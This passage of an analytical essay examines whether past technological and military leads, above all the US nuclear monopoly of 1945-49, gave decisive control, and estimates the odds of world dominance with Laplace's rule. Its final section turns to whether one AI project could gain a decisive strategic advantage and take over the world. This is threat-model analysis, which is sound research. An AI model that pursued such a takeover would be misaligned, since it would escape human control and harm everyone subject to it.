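The table gives two counts of American bombs. The lower is the official count in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher is from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The last column shows roughly how many bombers the air force had modified to carry the early bombs, which weighed four or five tonnes each.

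| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | Modified bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 15 (August) |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 22 (early in the year) |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 23 (early in the year) |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 35 (spring) |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | over 120 (January) |

The two counts probably conflict less than they seem to. The official figures for 1947 and 1948 are for the end of June. If Gartner's are for the end of December, the two series fit together, with 50 bombs in mid-1948, 110 at the end of 1948, 170 in mid-1949 and 235 at the end of 1949.

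The United States could have dropped fewer atomic bombs at short notice than it had in its stockpile. It stored the bombs in pieces, and in early 1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to put one together. When tension over Berlin rose that March, the only trained assembly team was in the Pacific preparing for a test. Strategic Air Command, the part of the air force that would have delivered the bombs, had six trained atomic crews in January 1948. Its planners doubted that they could have 20 bombs ready within a month. General George Kenney, who commanded it until late 1948, thought a successful attack would take at least 200, delivered all at once.

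Most of the bombers also needed bases in Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa to reach their targets. But the nuclear stockpile rose thirteenfold between mid-1947 and mid-1949.

### What the planners thought the bombs would do

For most of this period the officers who wrote the war plans did not know how many bombs existed. The first joint plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the United States had nine bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012). The next plan, Pincher, assumed that 17 Western divisions would face 113 Soviet ones, plus 84 from Soviet allies. The planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of continental Europe and the bombing to come afterward.

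By early 1949 the American war plan, called Trojan, assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, including eight to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. The first 25 would fall on the ninth day of the war. The plan still called for somewhat more bombs than the country had at the start of the year, by either count of its stockpile.

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic offensive against the Soviet Union would achieve. They gave the question to six officers from the three services, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) concluded in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million.

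They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would not "critically weaken the power of Soviet leadership to dominate the people", and that it would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. It also would not seriously hinder the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. After that the army would weaken as its fuel ran out, because the bombs would badly damage 60 to 75% of oil refining and nearly all production of high-grade aviation petrol.

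All of this assumed that every bomb reached its target, since the Joint Chiefs had asked another group to study the chances of delivery. Harmon and colleagues estimated that if only a quarter arrived, about 750,000 people would die and at most 9% of the Soviet urban area would be damaged. They also noted that American intelligence knew too little about Soviet atomic plants to assign any bombs to them. An offensive meant to preserve the monopoly would therefore have missed those plants, its most important target.

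The committee still called the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending", because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. It expected the bombing to save many Allied lives in the long war that would follow. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of its conclusions but described those about morale as informed opinion on a subject nobody could measure.

### A comparison with 1941 to 1945

The committee's doubt that atomic bombing would force a surrender is easier to believe because the Soviet Union had recently survived worse. The German invasion killed about 27 million Soviet people, ten times the committee's estimate for an atomic attack. By the end of 1941 Germany held territory that had contained about 40% of the Soviet population and produced more than half of the country's steel. Soviet steel output fell from 18.3 million tonnes in 1940 to 8.1 million in 1942, a drop of 56%,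 compared with the 35 to 50% of steel capacity that the committee expected atomic bombs to destroy. The Soviet economy shrank by about a third in those two years, but the government neither fell nor sued for peace.

The comparison with the German war somewhat understates the bomb's likely effect. The committee estimated 2.7 million deaths within about 30 days, or 90,000 a day, against an average of roughly 19,000 a day in the German war. In that war the Soviet Union also had American help, including a large share of its high-grade aviation fuel, which the atomic bombing would have cut off. And people who believed that Germany meant to enslave or exterminate them had a reason to fight on that an American demand for inspections would not have given them. Still, the history gives little support to the idea that 133 bombs would have brought a quick surrender.

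Japan had surrendered after two atomic bombs, but by August 1945 most of its navy had been sunk, conventional bombing had burned most of its large cities, and the Soviet Union had just entered the war against it.

### What the monopoly obtained

The United States could point to few gains from its monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years, Communists loyal to Moscow took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary. Czechoslovakia followed in February 1948.

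Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946. Truman later said he had forced them out with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly on its own terms. In June 1946 its delegate to the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first.

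*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the Baruch Plan's failure as "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to sink it. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, their interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had in the plan. Gromyko wrote decades later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" (quoted in Asterisk's history of nuclear proliferation). The monopoly let the United States offer generous terms, but that was of little use if the Soviet Union expected to build its own bomb anyway.

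In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, although newspapers reported them as atomic bombers. An airlift of about 275,000 flights supplied the city, and the Soviet Union ended the blockade in May 1949.

The monopoly did not deter the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but it may have helped to limit it. Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, and fear of war with an atomic power is one plausible reason. The same fear may have protected Western Europe more generally, though nobody has shown that Stalin planned to invade it. The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished deterrence, which stops an opponent from acting, from compellence, which forces an opponent to do something or undo something already done. The monopoly may have achieved some deterrence,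 but it is hard to find any compellence, and domination requires a great deal of it.

### Proposals for an ultimatum or a preventive war

Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. From 1945 Russell argued that the United States should use it to force the creation of a world authority with sole control of major weapons, and should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give way, and that if he didn't, a war then would be terrible but less so than a later war between two atomic powers. Russell's aim was close to Bostrom's singleton.

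The mathematician John von Neumann expected a war with the Soviet Union sooner or later and wanted the United States to strike first. After his death, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that if people wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he wanted to know why not today. The magazine dated the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, suggested in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic programme of any country that was not a firm ally. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kenney wrote to the air force's chief of staff that striking first "would not be a preventive war, because we are already at war".

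Neither President Truman nor his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, started a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Truman told the country in September 1950 that the United States did not believe in preventive war. In the same weeks he rebuked his navy secretary for advocating it, and the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bomb plants in a week. Eisenhower dismissed the idea in 1953, saying there were not enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets". But a few months later he wrote privately that if the arms race became unbearable, duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment.

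The United States decided against preventive war partly because of conscience and public opinion, and partly because it doubted that an attack would succeed. NSC-68, the government's main review of Cold War strategy, rejected preventive war in April 1950. It said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that it would probably not force a surrender and would leave the Soviet army able to take most of Europe and Asia. The United States had sent its wartime army home. It had 218 combat-ready air groups at the end of the war and two by December 1946.

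Russell's ultimatum could have worked without the means to carry it out, since a threat can succeed if the other side believes it. But Stalin had some reason to doubt it. Soviet spies had passed on figures for American uranium and plutonium production, so he may have known that the arsenal was small. The ultimatum would also have had to demand indefinite inspections throughout a closed country, which Stalin could easily have seen as the end of his rule. He might still have yielded, but the officials who would have had to carry out the threat did not think they could quickly win the war it risked.

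### How long Americans thought they had

Leaders also had less reason to hurry than it seems in hindsight, because most of them expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin reports that estimates ranged from two years to twenty, and that some people thought the monopoly would never end.

| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb expected |
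|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was secret |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

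The Soviet test came in August 1949, before even the earliest date the CIA had predicted less than a year earlier. Vandenberg, the only forecaster in the table to guess too early, changed his estimate to five years within months. Gordin points out that people kept saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, counting from the current year each time.

People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which he thought would hold the Soviet programme back, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. The shortage did slow the programme, but uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Stalin could push the whole economy toward the bomb even though the population was hungry. Soviet agents inside the American project also supplied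 the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Groves knew more than almost anyone about the spying but seems to have left it out of his forecasts.

The bomb spread much faster than Britain's cotton machinery had, largely because Stalin made building one his first priority after Hiroshima. Forecasts of how long the lead would last mattered almost as much to the country that held it as the lead itself, because a president who expects a ten-year monopoly has little reason to risk war in its third year.

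### Whether four years was enough

In a 2018 online discussion, Paul Christiano judged that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons looked like a decisive strategic advantage, and guessed that two years would have been too short. He thought no other technology had come close to giving such power so quickly. He roughly estimated that the bomb took about four years to build and that atomic explosives took another four to become much more cost-effective than conventional ones, while the world economy took about twenty years to double. He wanted historians to check this estimate. He also thought that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and did not push it.

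Several people replied that the United States had no decisive advantage to press, because its stockpile was tiny and its slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to get past a new generation of jet fighters. Another critic argued that much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret sites that 1940s bombers could not have found or hit. Nobody knew at the time that the lead would last four years, so nobody could have planned around it. One reader thought the bomb was not unusual, since a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War.

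The best reply came from a defender of Christiano's view, who said that the stockpile was small because the United States chose not to exploit its lead. On this view, a government bent on domination would have kept its factories on a war footing from August 1945, maintained its bombs and cleared the way for the bombers with a conventional air campaign. It would have needed only to make the Soviet Union surrender, not to flatten it, and a dozen bombs on the capital and the main centres of war production might have been enough.

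The wartime production schedule supports the first half of this argument. On 30 July 1945 Groves told the army's chief of staff to expect three or four bombs in September, about as many in October, at least five in November and seven in December, with a faster rate after that. At seven a month through 1946, the United States would have had about 100 bombs by the end of that year, but it had about ten. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the plutonium reactors developed faults in 1946 and the engineers had to shut one down and run the others at reduced power. But scientists also left for the universities, and nobody in government pressed for more bombs until relations with Moscow had become much worse.

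The second half of the argument is much weaker. The Harmon committee assumed that 133 bombs would all be delivered, and it still did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. An attack at the end of 1946 would have used only a hundred bombs, dropped by less accurate crews, on a country that had just survived the loss of 27 million people. A defender of the argument could answer that the committee was guessing about Soviet morale, as the Joint Chiefs admitted. Perhaps destroying a few cities without warning would have made the government give in when a slow invasion had not, but there is no evidence either way.

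To keep its monopoly after defeating the Soviet Union, the United States would also have had to permanently prevent every other country from building a bomb. One sceptic in the 2018 discussion doubted that it could have known where to look, and cited Israel. In 1968 the CIA still said Israel might build a bomb in the next several years, when Israel already had one. But if the United States had just destroyed Moscow, it could have demanded inspections that no government accepted in the 1960s.

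The American nuclear monopoly was probably not a decisive advantage. The United States might have gained one if it had kept producing bombs at full speed and accepted years of war and many millions of deaths, but this is much less certain than the phrase "four-year lead" suggests. The monopoly did not produce decisive control, both because the American lead was too small while the monopoly lasted and because the United States was unwilling to use it.

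### Whether nuclear states get their way more often

One four-year episode cannot show how useful nuclear weapons are for coercion in general, so political scientists have studied other cases. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up and threatened force if it refused. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for threats by other states. After Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other differences between the cases, such as the balance of conventional forces, they found that nuclear weapons gave no clear advantage.

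One explanation is that nuclear threats are a poor way to take things from another country. A state can destroy a province with nuclear bombs but cannot occupy it with them. Using them against a weaker country over a modest demand would also damage the attacker's reputation and alliances so much that the target has good reason to doubt the threat.

Matthew Kroenig got a very different answer by comparing the side with more warheads to the side with fewer in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its main goals 54% of the time, and the side with fewer about 17% of the time. Kroenig argues that a crisis between nuclear states is a contest in taking risks, and that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk, even if it would still suffer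 horribly.

Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that Kroenig's data count a crisis several times if it involved several nuclear states, so the 52 observations contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. The United States was also the superior side in many of the pairs of states, and it usually had other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but it also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean. Either advantage could explain why the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and so could Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

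The results depend on the choice of cases as much as on the statistics. Using a broad list of international crises, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found in 2009 that nuclear states tended to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of explicit threats leaves out demands that succeed because everyone already knows what the stronger side could do. It may also include too many hard cases, because states tend to spell out a threat when quieter pressure has failed. The low success rate they found therefore probably understates the influence of nuclear weapons somewhat.

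But even Kroenig's figures measure success in a crisis, which might mean only that an opponent removes some missiles or stops a blockade. Nobody in this debate has found a case in which a nuclear state used its arsenal to gain lasting rule over another state.

### Superiority after the monopoly

The American nuclear stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949, when the monopoly ended, to 2,422 in 1955 and 22,229 in 1961, according to the Department of Energy. The Soviet Union had about 200 in 1955 and perhaps 2,500 in 1961, few of which could reach the United States. By 1955 American planners expected an atomic campaign to cause the total loss of 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. If the United States could ever have destroyed the Soviet Union as a functioning state and survived, it was probably in the 1950s, after its monopoly had ended.

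Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, even a lead of about nine to one in warheads was not enough to make an American president willing to fight. During the Berlin crisis of September 1961, Carl Kaysen, who worked on Kennedy's national security staff, sketched a surprise attack on the small number of Soviet bases from which missiles and bombers could hit the United States. He thought it had a fair chance of working but warned that a handful of surviving weapons could kill millions of Americans, and Kennedy did not pursue the plan. Two years later, military advisers told Kennedy that even if the United States struck first, it could no longer avoid unacceptable losses.

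The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States had regained the ability to disarm its rivals. Since the Cold War, Russia had lost 58% of its intercontinental missiles, 39% of its long-range bombers and 80% of its missile submarines, while American missiles had become more accurate. In their model, a surprise attack on Russian forces at normal peacetime alert had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held up when they assumed that American weapons were less accurate or less reliable, or that Russian silos were harder.

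A US defence official replied that Washington was not seeking this kind of superiority, and the Russian arms specialist Pavel Podvig doubted that any leader would trust such a calculation. Even if a model gives good odds of destroying every submarine, one might escape, and it could destroy several American cities. Lieber and Press thought that superiority might give the United States leverage in a crisis, but they did not predict an American attack.

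That leverage is hard to find in later events. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, and the United States responded to both mainly with diplomacy and sanctions. Russia meanwhile built new mobile missiles and submarines, which made a disarming strike harder again. If Lieber and Press were right, the United States had for some years an advantage over its main rival that it had sought for most of the Cold War, but it did not use that advantage or gain any visible concession from it.

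## What frequency the cases support

The American nuclear monopoly ended without giving the United States control over the Soviet Union. None of the other large leads gave its holder control of the world either, though several gave control of a smaller area. The table counts each of the five leads as one case, and its last column shows which step from lead to control stopped the holder.

| Lead | Rough size | How long it lasted | Highest level of control gained | What stopped it going further |
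|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese expeditions, from 1510 | Steel, horses and guns against peoples who had none; in Asia, better ships and forts | Decades in Chile, longer in Mexico and Peru | Local: Mexico and Peru for about 300 years | Size: too small against Asia's land empires |
| European armies in Africa and Asia, about 1840 to 1914 | Rifles that fired several times faster, steamers, quinine | About 75 years | Local: most of Africa and much of Asia | Size: no colonial power was far ahead of the others |
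| Britain's industrial lead, about 1815 to 1900 | Four times Germany's manufacturing per person in 1860, but only 40% more total output in 1870 | 30 to 50 years over Germany | Local in its colonies; trading privileges in China | Size: the other great powers together produced more |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949 | By mid-1949, about 170 bombs against none | Four years | None over the Soviet Union | Size, and the choice not to attack |
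| American military superiority since 1991 | Over two-fifths of the world's military spending in 2008 | More than 30 years | None that lasted in Iraq or Afghanistan | Lasting rule in those wars; size against nuclear-armed states |

Size appears in every row because a lead over one opponent may be no lead over another. Britain's Maxim guns gave it an enormous advantage over the Mahdists in 1898 but very little over France, which had modern guns of its own.

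Political scientists disagree about whether the last of these leads still exists. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States remains safely above China and far above everyone else. *The End of the American Era*, a reply, agrees that the United States is still the most powerful country but argues that it is no longer the only great power.

### Frequencies by level of control

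Three of the five leads brought lasting local control. Counting campaigns instead of leads also gives a substantial success rate before the First World War. Seven of the eighteen Iberian expeditions succeeded, or 39%, and the stronger side won about four-fifths of the unequal wars of the late nineteenth century, though some victors, such as Britain in Afghanistan, never managed to rule the country they had beaten. Since 1945 the stronger side has won at most about half of such wars, and lasting annexation has become rare, though China has ruled Tibet since 1951.

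Regional dominance is less common. Of the six great powers that Mearsheimer lists as having tried for it, one succeeded (17%). Spain could also count as a success, because in both Mexico and Peru it destroyed the strongest state in the region and no rival took that state's place. If Spain is counted, two of the eighteen Iberian expeditions (11%) and one of the five leads (20%) led to regional dominance. Britain's supremacy in India would be another candidate, but Britain gained most of it before its industrial lead.

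World dominance has a frequency of zero, whether the unit is a lead, a war or an expedition.

### Older systems that one power came to dominate

Most of what scholars believe about balancing comes from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Napoleon and Hitler. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of seven international systems elsewhere, ranging from the Middle East under Assyria after 900 BC to East Asia before 1900. An international system is a group of states that each have to take the others into account. The editors classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours stayed free, as the Parthian Empire did beside Rome. The usual result in these cases was "hegemony, not balance".

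Threatened states may fail to unite against a rising power partly because each would rather leave the burden of resisting it to the others. A state may also join the rising power against a nearer enemy, as Tlaxcala joined Cortés against the Aztecs. When several states are ambitious, their neighbours may not know which of them to fear until it is too late.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, identified two conditions that make domination likely. The rising power can govern what it conquers, so that each conquest adds to its strength, and no new great powers can enter the system from outside. Modern Europe did not meet the second condition, because Russia and later the United States entered from its edges and helped defeat whichever state was winning. Today's international system covers the whole planet, so no new power can enter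 from outside.

These findings are strong evidence against the claim that rivals always balance in time, but they do not show how often rivals fail to do so. Wohlforth and colleagues argued that their choice of cases did not matter, since a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. That is sound for a refutation, but cases chosen to refute a rule may include far more exceptions than a fair sample would. The political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded from four books on the subject that the strong form of balance-of-power theory cannot survive, though a weaker one might (*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Duck of Minerva).

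The political scientist David Wilkinson has studied this more systematically by coding how power was distributed across whole international systems at regular dates. He uses seven categories: empire, hegemony, unipolarity, two, three, or more than three great powers, and no great powers. *The Globalization of the World Systems* (Wilkinson 2004) compared timelines for north-east Africa, south-west Asia, India and the Far East with common theories about which distribution is normal. Several competing great powers looked like the norm only in south-west Asia, and empire only in north-east Africa. The systems did not steadily become more centralised as they aged. His earlier *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System* (1999) coded the Far East at 25-year intervals over nearly three thousand years and also found no support for the idea that many powers, hegemony or empire is the normal state.

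Wilkinson described the world of 2004 as unipolar, with one superpower, which he distinguished from hegemony and empire. By his coding, even the widest American lead did not amount to domination.

The share of time a system spends under one dominant power is also different from the success rate of bids for dominance. Suppose ten states bid for dominance one after another and each bid lasts 20 years. Nine fail, and the tenth succeeds and rules for 200 years. The system then spends half of its 400 years under one power, although only one bid in ten succeeded. Long-lasting empires therefore make domination look easier to achieve than it was. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, report that in every complex system a single state rose above the rest at some point. This could be true even if any particular state had a low chance of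 success.

### Qin's unification of China

China's unification in 221 BC is the clearest case of one state conquering all its rivals. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui asks why this happened in China but not in early modern Europe, although both had many independent states that fought constantly and allied against the strongest.

In the early fourth century BC, Qin was one of seven large states and not the strongest. In 356 BC its minister Shang Yang began to reorganise it for war. The government registered households for tax and military service, gave land and rank to soldiers who killed enemies, and replaced hereditary nobles with appointed officials. Qin could then raise larger armies, and tax and conscript the people it conquered.

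Hui calls such changes self-strengthening reforms and argues that they worked together with two other methods, dividing opponents and deceiving them. Qin made peace with distant states while it attacked near ones, and it bribed ministers in rival courts. In 340 BC Shang Yang invited the commander of Wei's army, an old friend, to a banquet to discuss peace, captured him, and defeated his troops. Several coalitions formed against Qin, but none held together long enough to break it. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one by one. Qi, the last, had mostly stayed out of the fighting.

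Qin's rivals had similar weapons, and some had begun their own reforms earlier, so Qin did not start with a large technological lead. Unification came 135 years after Shang Yang's first reforms, a far longer period than any lead, measured in years, that Britain held over its followers. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often a large lead produces control, but it does show that balancing can fail completely against a state that grows stronger with each conquest.

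Even this case is hard to score, because the unification outlasted the dynasty that achieved it. Qin's dynasty fell in 206 BC, only fifteen years after unification, but the Han dynasty reunited the country within a few years, kept much of Qin's administration, and ruled for most of the next four centuries.

In 2013 Peter Turchin and colleagues published a computer model of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, in which warfare on horseback spread from the Eurasian steppe and intensified competition between societies. The model accounted for about 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared. In their later statistical test on data from hundreds of past societies, farming and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, were the best predictors of how large and complex societies became.

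This is good evidence that better weapons led to bigger states, but many states had those weapons. Cavalry spread to all the competitors in a region, and the winners were rarely the people who had used it first. The Mongols built a huge empire with mounted archers, but about two thousand years after mounted archery began.

### Laplace's rule of succession

An outcome that has never happened in a handful of cases has an observed frequency of zero, but it would be rash to call it impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate its chance. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, his rule of succession gives the chance that it will occur in the next case as

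(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For world dominance, s is zero, so the estimate is 1/(n + 2). The five leads in the table give 1/7, or about 14%. A list of twenty large leads, none of which produced world dominance, would give 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The rule assumes that every lead has the same unknown chance p of success, and that the cases are independent once p is fixed. It also assumes that before we see any cases, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If p is the true chance, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes the high values of p less believable. The estimate is the average of all possible values of p, each weighted by how well it explains the failures:

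∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

The rule gives the same result as if we had seen one success and one failure before we began counting. With no cases, it therefore puts the chance of world dominance at 50%. Five failures reduce that chance to 14%, but much of the 14% comes from the starting assumption.

Other starting assumptions are just as defensible. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each. It gives 8% for five cases and 2.4% for twenty. The answer also changes if we divide the outcomes more finely. If we start with four equally likely outcomes (no control, local control, regional dominance and world dominance), five cases without world dominance put its probability at 1/9, or 11%.

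A small sample also leaves a wide range of possible rates. If the true rate were 45%, we would still see no successes in five cases about one time in twenty. With twenty cases, a true rate of 14% would give the same chance of seeing no successes.

In his own example, Laplace calculated the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow from the number of days it was known to have risen, then added that anyone who understood why it rises would be far more confident. Similarly, we can judge a future leader's chances better by knowing why Britain failed to dominate Europe than by knowing only that it failed.

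### Why these estimates are fragile

The five cases overlap. Britain fought many of the colonial wars during its industrial lead. The United States held the last two leads, and its nuclear weapons and those of its rivals shaped both. If the five cases provide only as much information as three independent ones, Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%. The rule gives 50% when there are no cases, so having less evidence makes world dominance look more likely.

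There may be only one case at the scale of the whole world. Wilkinson's *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System* traces how fourteen civilisations merged into one. A system that spans the planet has existed for less than two centuries, and every attempt to dominate it has been part of the same continuous history, in which each state learned from the last attempt.

Adding cases does not help if they are irrelevant. MacDonald's list has 193 colonial wars, none of which led to world dominance. Counting each as a failure in Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/195, or about 0.5%, but the small armies that fought these wars were not trying to take over the world and could not have done so. The rule does not account for this, so the estimate depends largely on which cases one includes.

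Selection bias affects the local cases most, because people remember Cortés and Pizarro better than the failed Welser expedition to Venezuela. Adding six forgotten failures would lower the Iberian success rate from 39% to 29%. World dominance does not have this problem. Nobody would overlook a state that had ruled the world, so any forgotten leads would be failures.

Some bias runs the other way, because lists of wars leave out cases where the lead was so large that the weaker side gave in without much of a fight. Lyall and Wilson counted only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so their data would not include a ruler who signed away his independence when a gunboat arrived. Leaving out these successes for the leading side makes control look rarer than it was.

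Pooling leads of different sizes may matter more than either bias. Some local leads were overwhelming, like Kitchener's at Omdurman, but none of the world-level leads was. Britain produced about 9% of the world's output in 1870, and the United States produced somewhat more than a quarter in the late 1940s. No state since 1500 has produced more than everyone else combined. The five failures are therefore evidence that moderate leads over the rest of the world do not bring world dominance. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if one state had a lead over all its rivals as large as Britain's over the Mahdist state.

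For the same reason, the record contains little evidence about the later steps at world scale. No leader has been strong enough to defeat all its rivals together, so nobody knows whether such a victory would lead to lasting rule. The only evidence comes from smaller conquests, whose results have shifted from long colonial rule in the nineteenth century to failed occupations in the last fifty years.

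The other problem is that the table records what leaders did, while a decisive strategic advantage concerns what they could have done. The nuclear monopoly probably was not decisive, but the question is open. If it was decisive and the United States chose not to use it, the count becomes one success in five, and the rule gives 2/7, or about 29%. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the monopoly was decisive would weight the two answers accordingly and get 0.8 × 1/7 + 0.2 × 2/7, or about 17%.

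American nuclear superiority in the mid-1950s raises the same question. Adding that period as a sixth case and counting both it and the monopoly as unused advantages gives 3/8, or 38%. This count is generous, because a country that can destroy one rival may still be unable to dominate the world afterward.

### Conclusions that survive the choice of cases

| Choice | World dominance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
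| Twenty leads, scored by control gained | 0 of 20 | 4.5% |
| Five leads, scored by control gained | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| The same five, treated as three independent cases | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Nuclear monopoly counted as an unused advantage | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Monopoly and 1950s superiority both counted | 2 of 6 | 38% |

The estimates range from about one in twenty to nearly two in five, so no single figure deserves much trust, but all are below half. The short argument about AI assumes that leaders usually end up dominating. If domination means control of the world, the modern record does not support that assumption under any of these choices. But five cases, or even twenty, are too few to rule out a one-in-ten chance of such control.

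If domination means local control over a much weaker people, the premise is roughly true for the nineteenth century. It is doubtful for the sixteenth, when most of the known expeditions failed or stalled, and false for the period since 1945.

Applying Laplace's rule to the five leads gives 57% for local control (three of five), 29% for regional dominance if Spain counts (one of five), and 14% for world dominance (none of five). World dominance cannot be more common than regional dominance, because a state that dominates the world also dominates every region in it, but the sizes of the gaps depend on the cases.

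Counting each older international system as a world of its own is the only change to the reference class that might raise the estimate for world dominance above half. To the people of the Warring States, Qin's conquest covered nearly everything that mattered politically, and the case studies by Kaufman and colleagues contain several similar outcomes. These cases plainly show that a closed group of states can end up under one ruler. But they are poor evidence that a large technological lead produces that result, because Qin won without one and took more than a century to do it.

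## Whether a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, which was too short to produce decisive control. But if AI made invention much faster, a few months might bring as many new weapons as four years did in the 1940s, and a much shorter lead might be enough to win a war. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this idea to argue that one AI project could become able to take over the world even if AI improved gradually. He later found a mistake that undoes much of the argument.

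Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean rapid but continuous progress, with many companies and countries advancing together. People who expect one usually conclude that nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the leader's rivals will be only slightly behind and can ally against it. They often cite Paul Christiano, whom Kokotajlo had heard predict a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that prediction but argued that a single project might still get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

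### The 2019 argument

His first premise is that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the entire world of thirty years earlier. To compare countries from different dates, he borrowed the rating system that chess players use. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that the stronger player wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of 400 points gives the stronger side about a 90% chance of winning. Kokotajlo guessed that in 1939 Germany was about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. Differences add up, so Germany would have had at least a 99% chance of beating Luxembourg. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, giving them a 15% chance. He put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the whole world in 1910.

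His evidence for the premise was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. In a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer planes. He also thought that any great power of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

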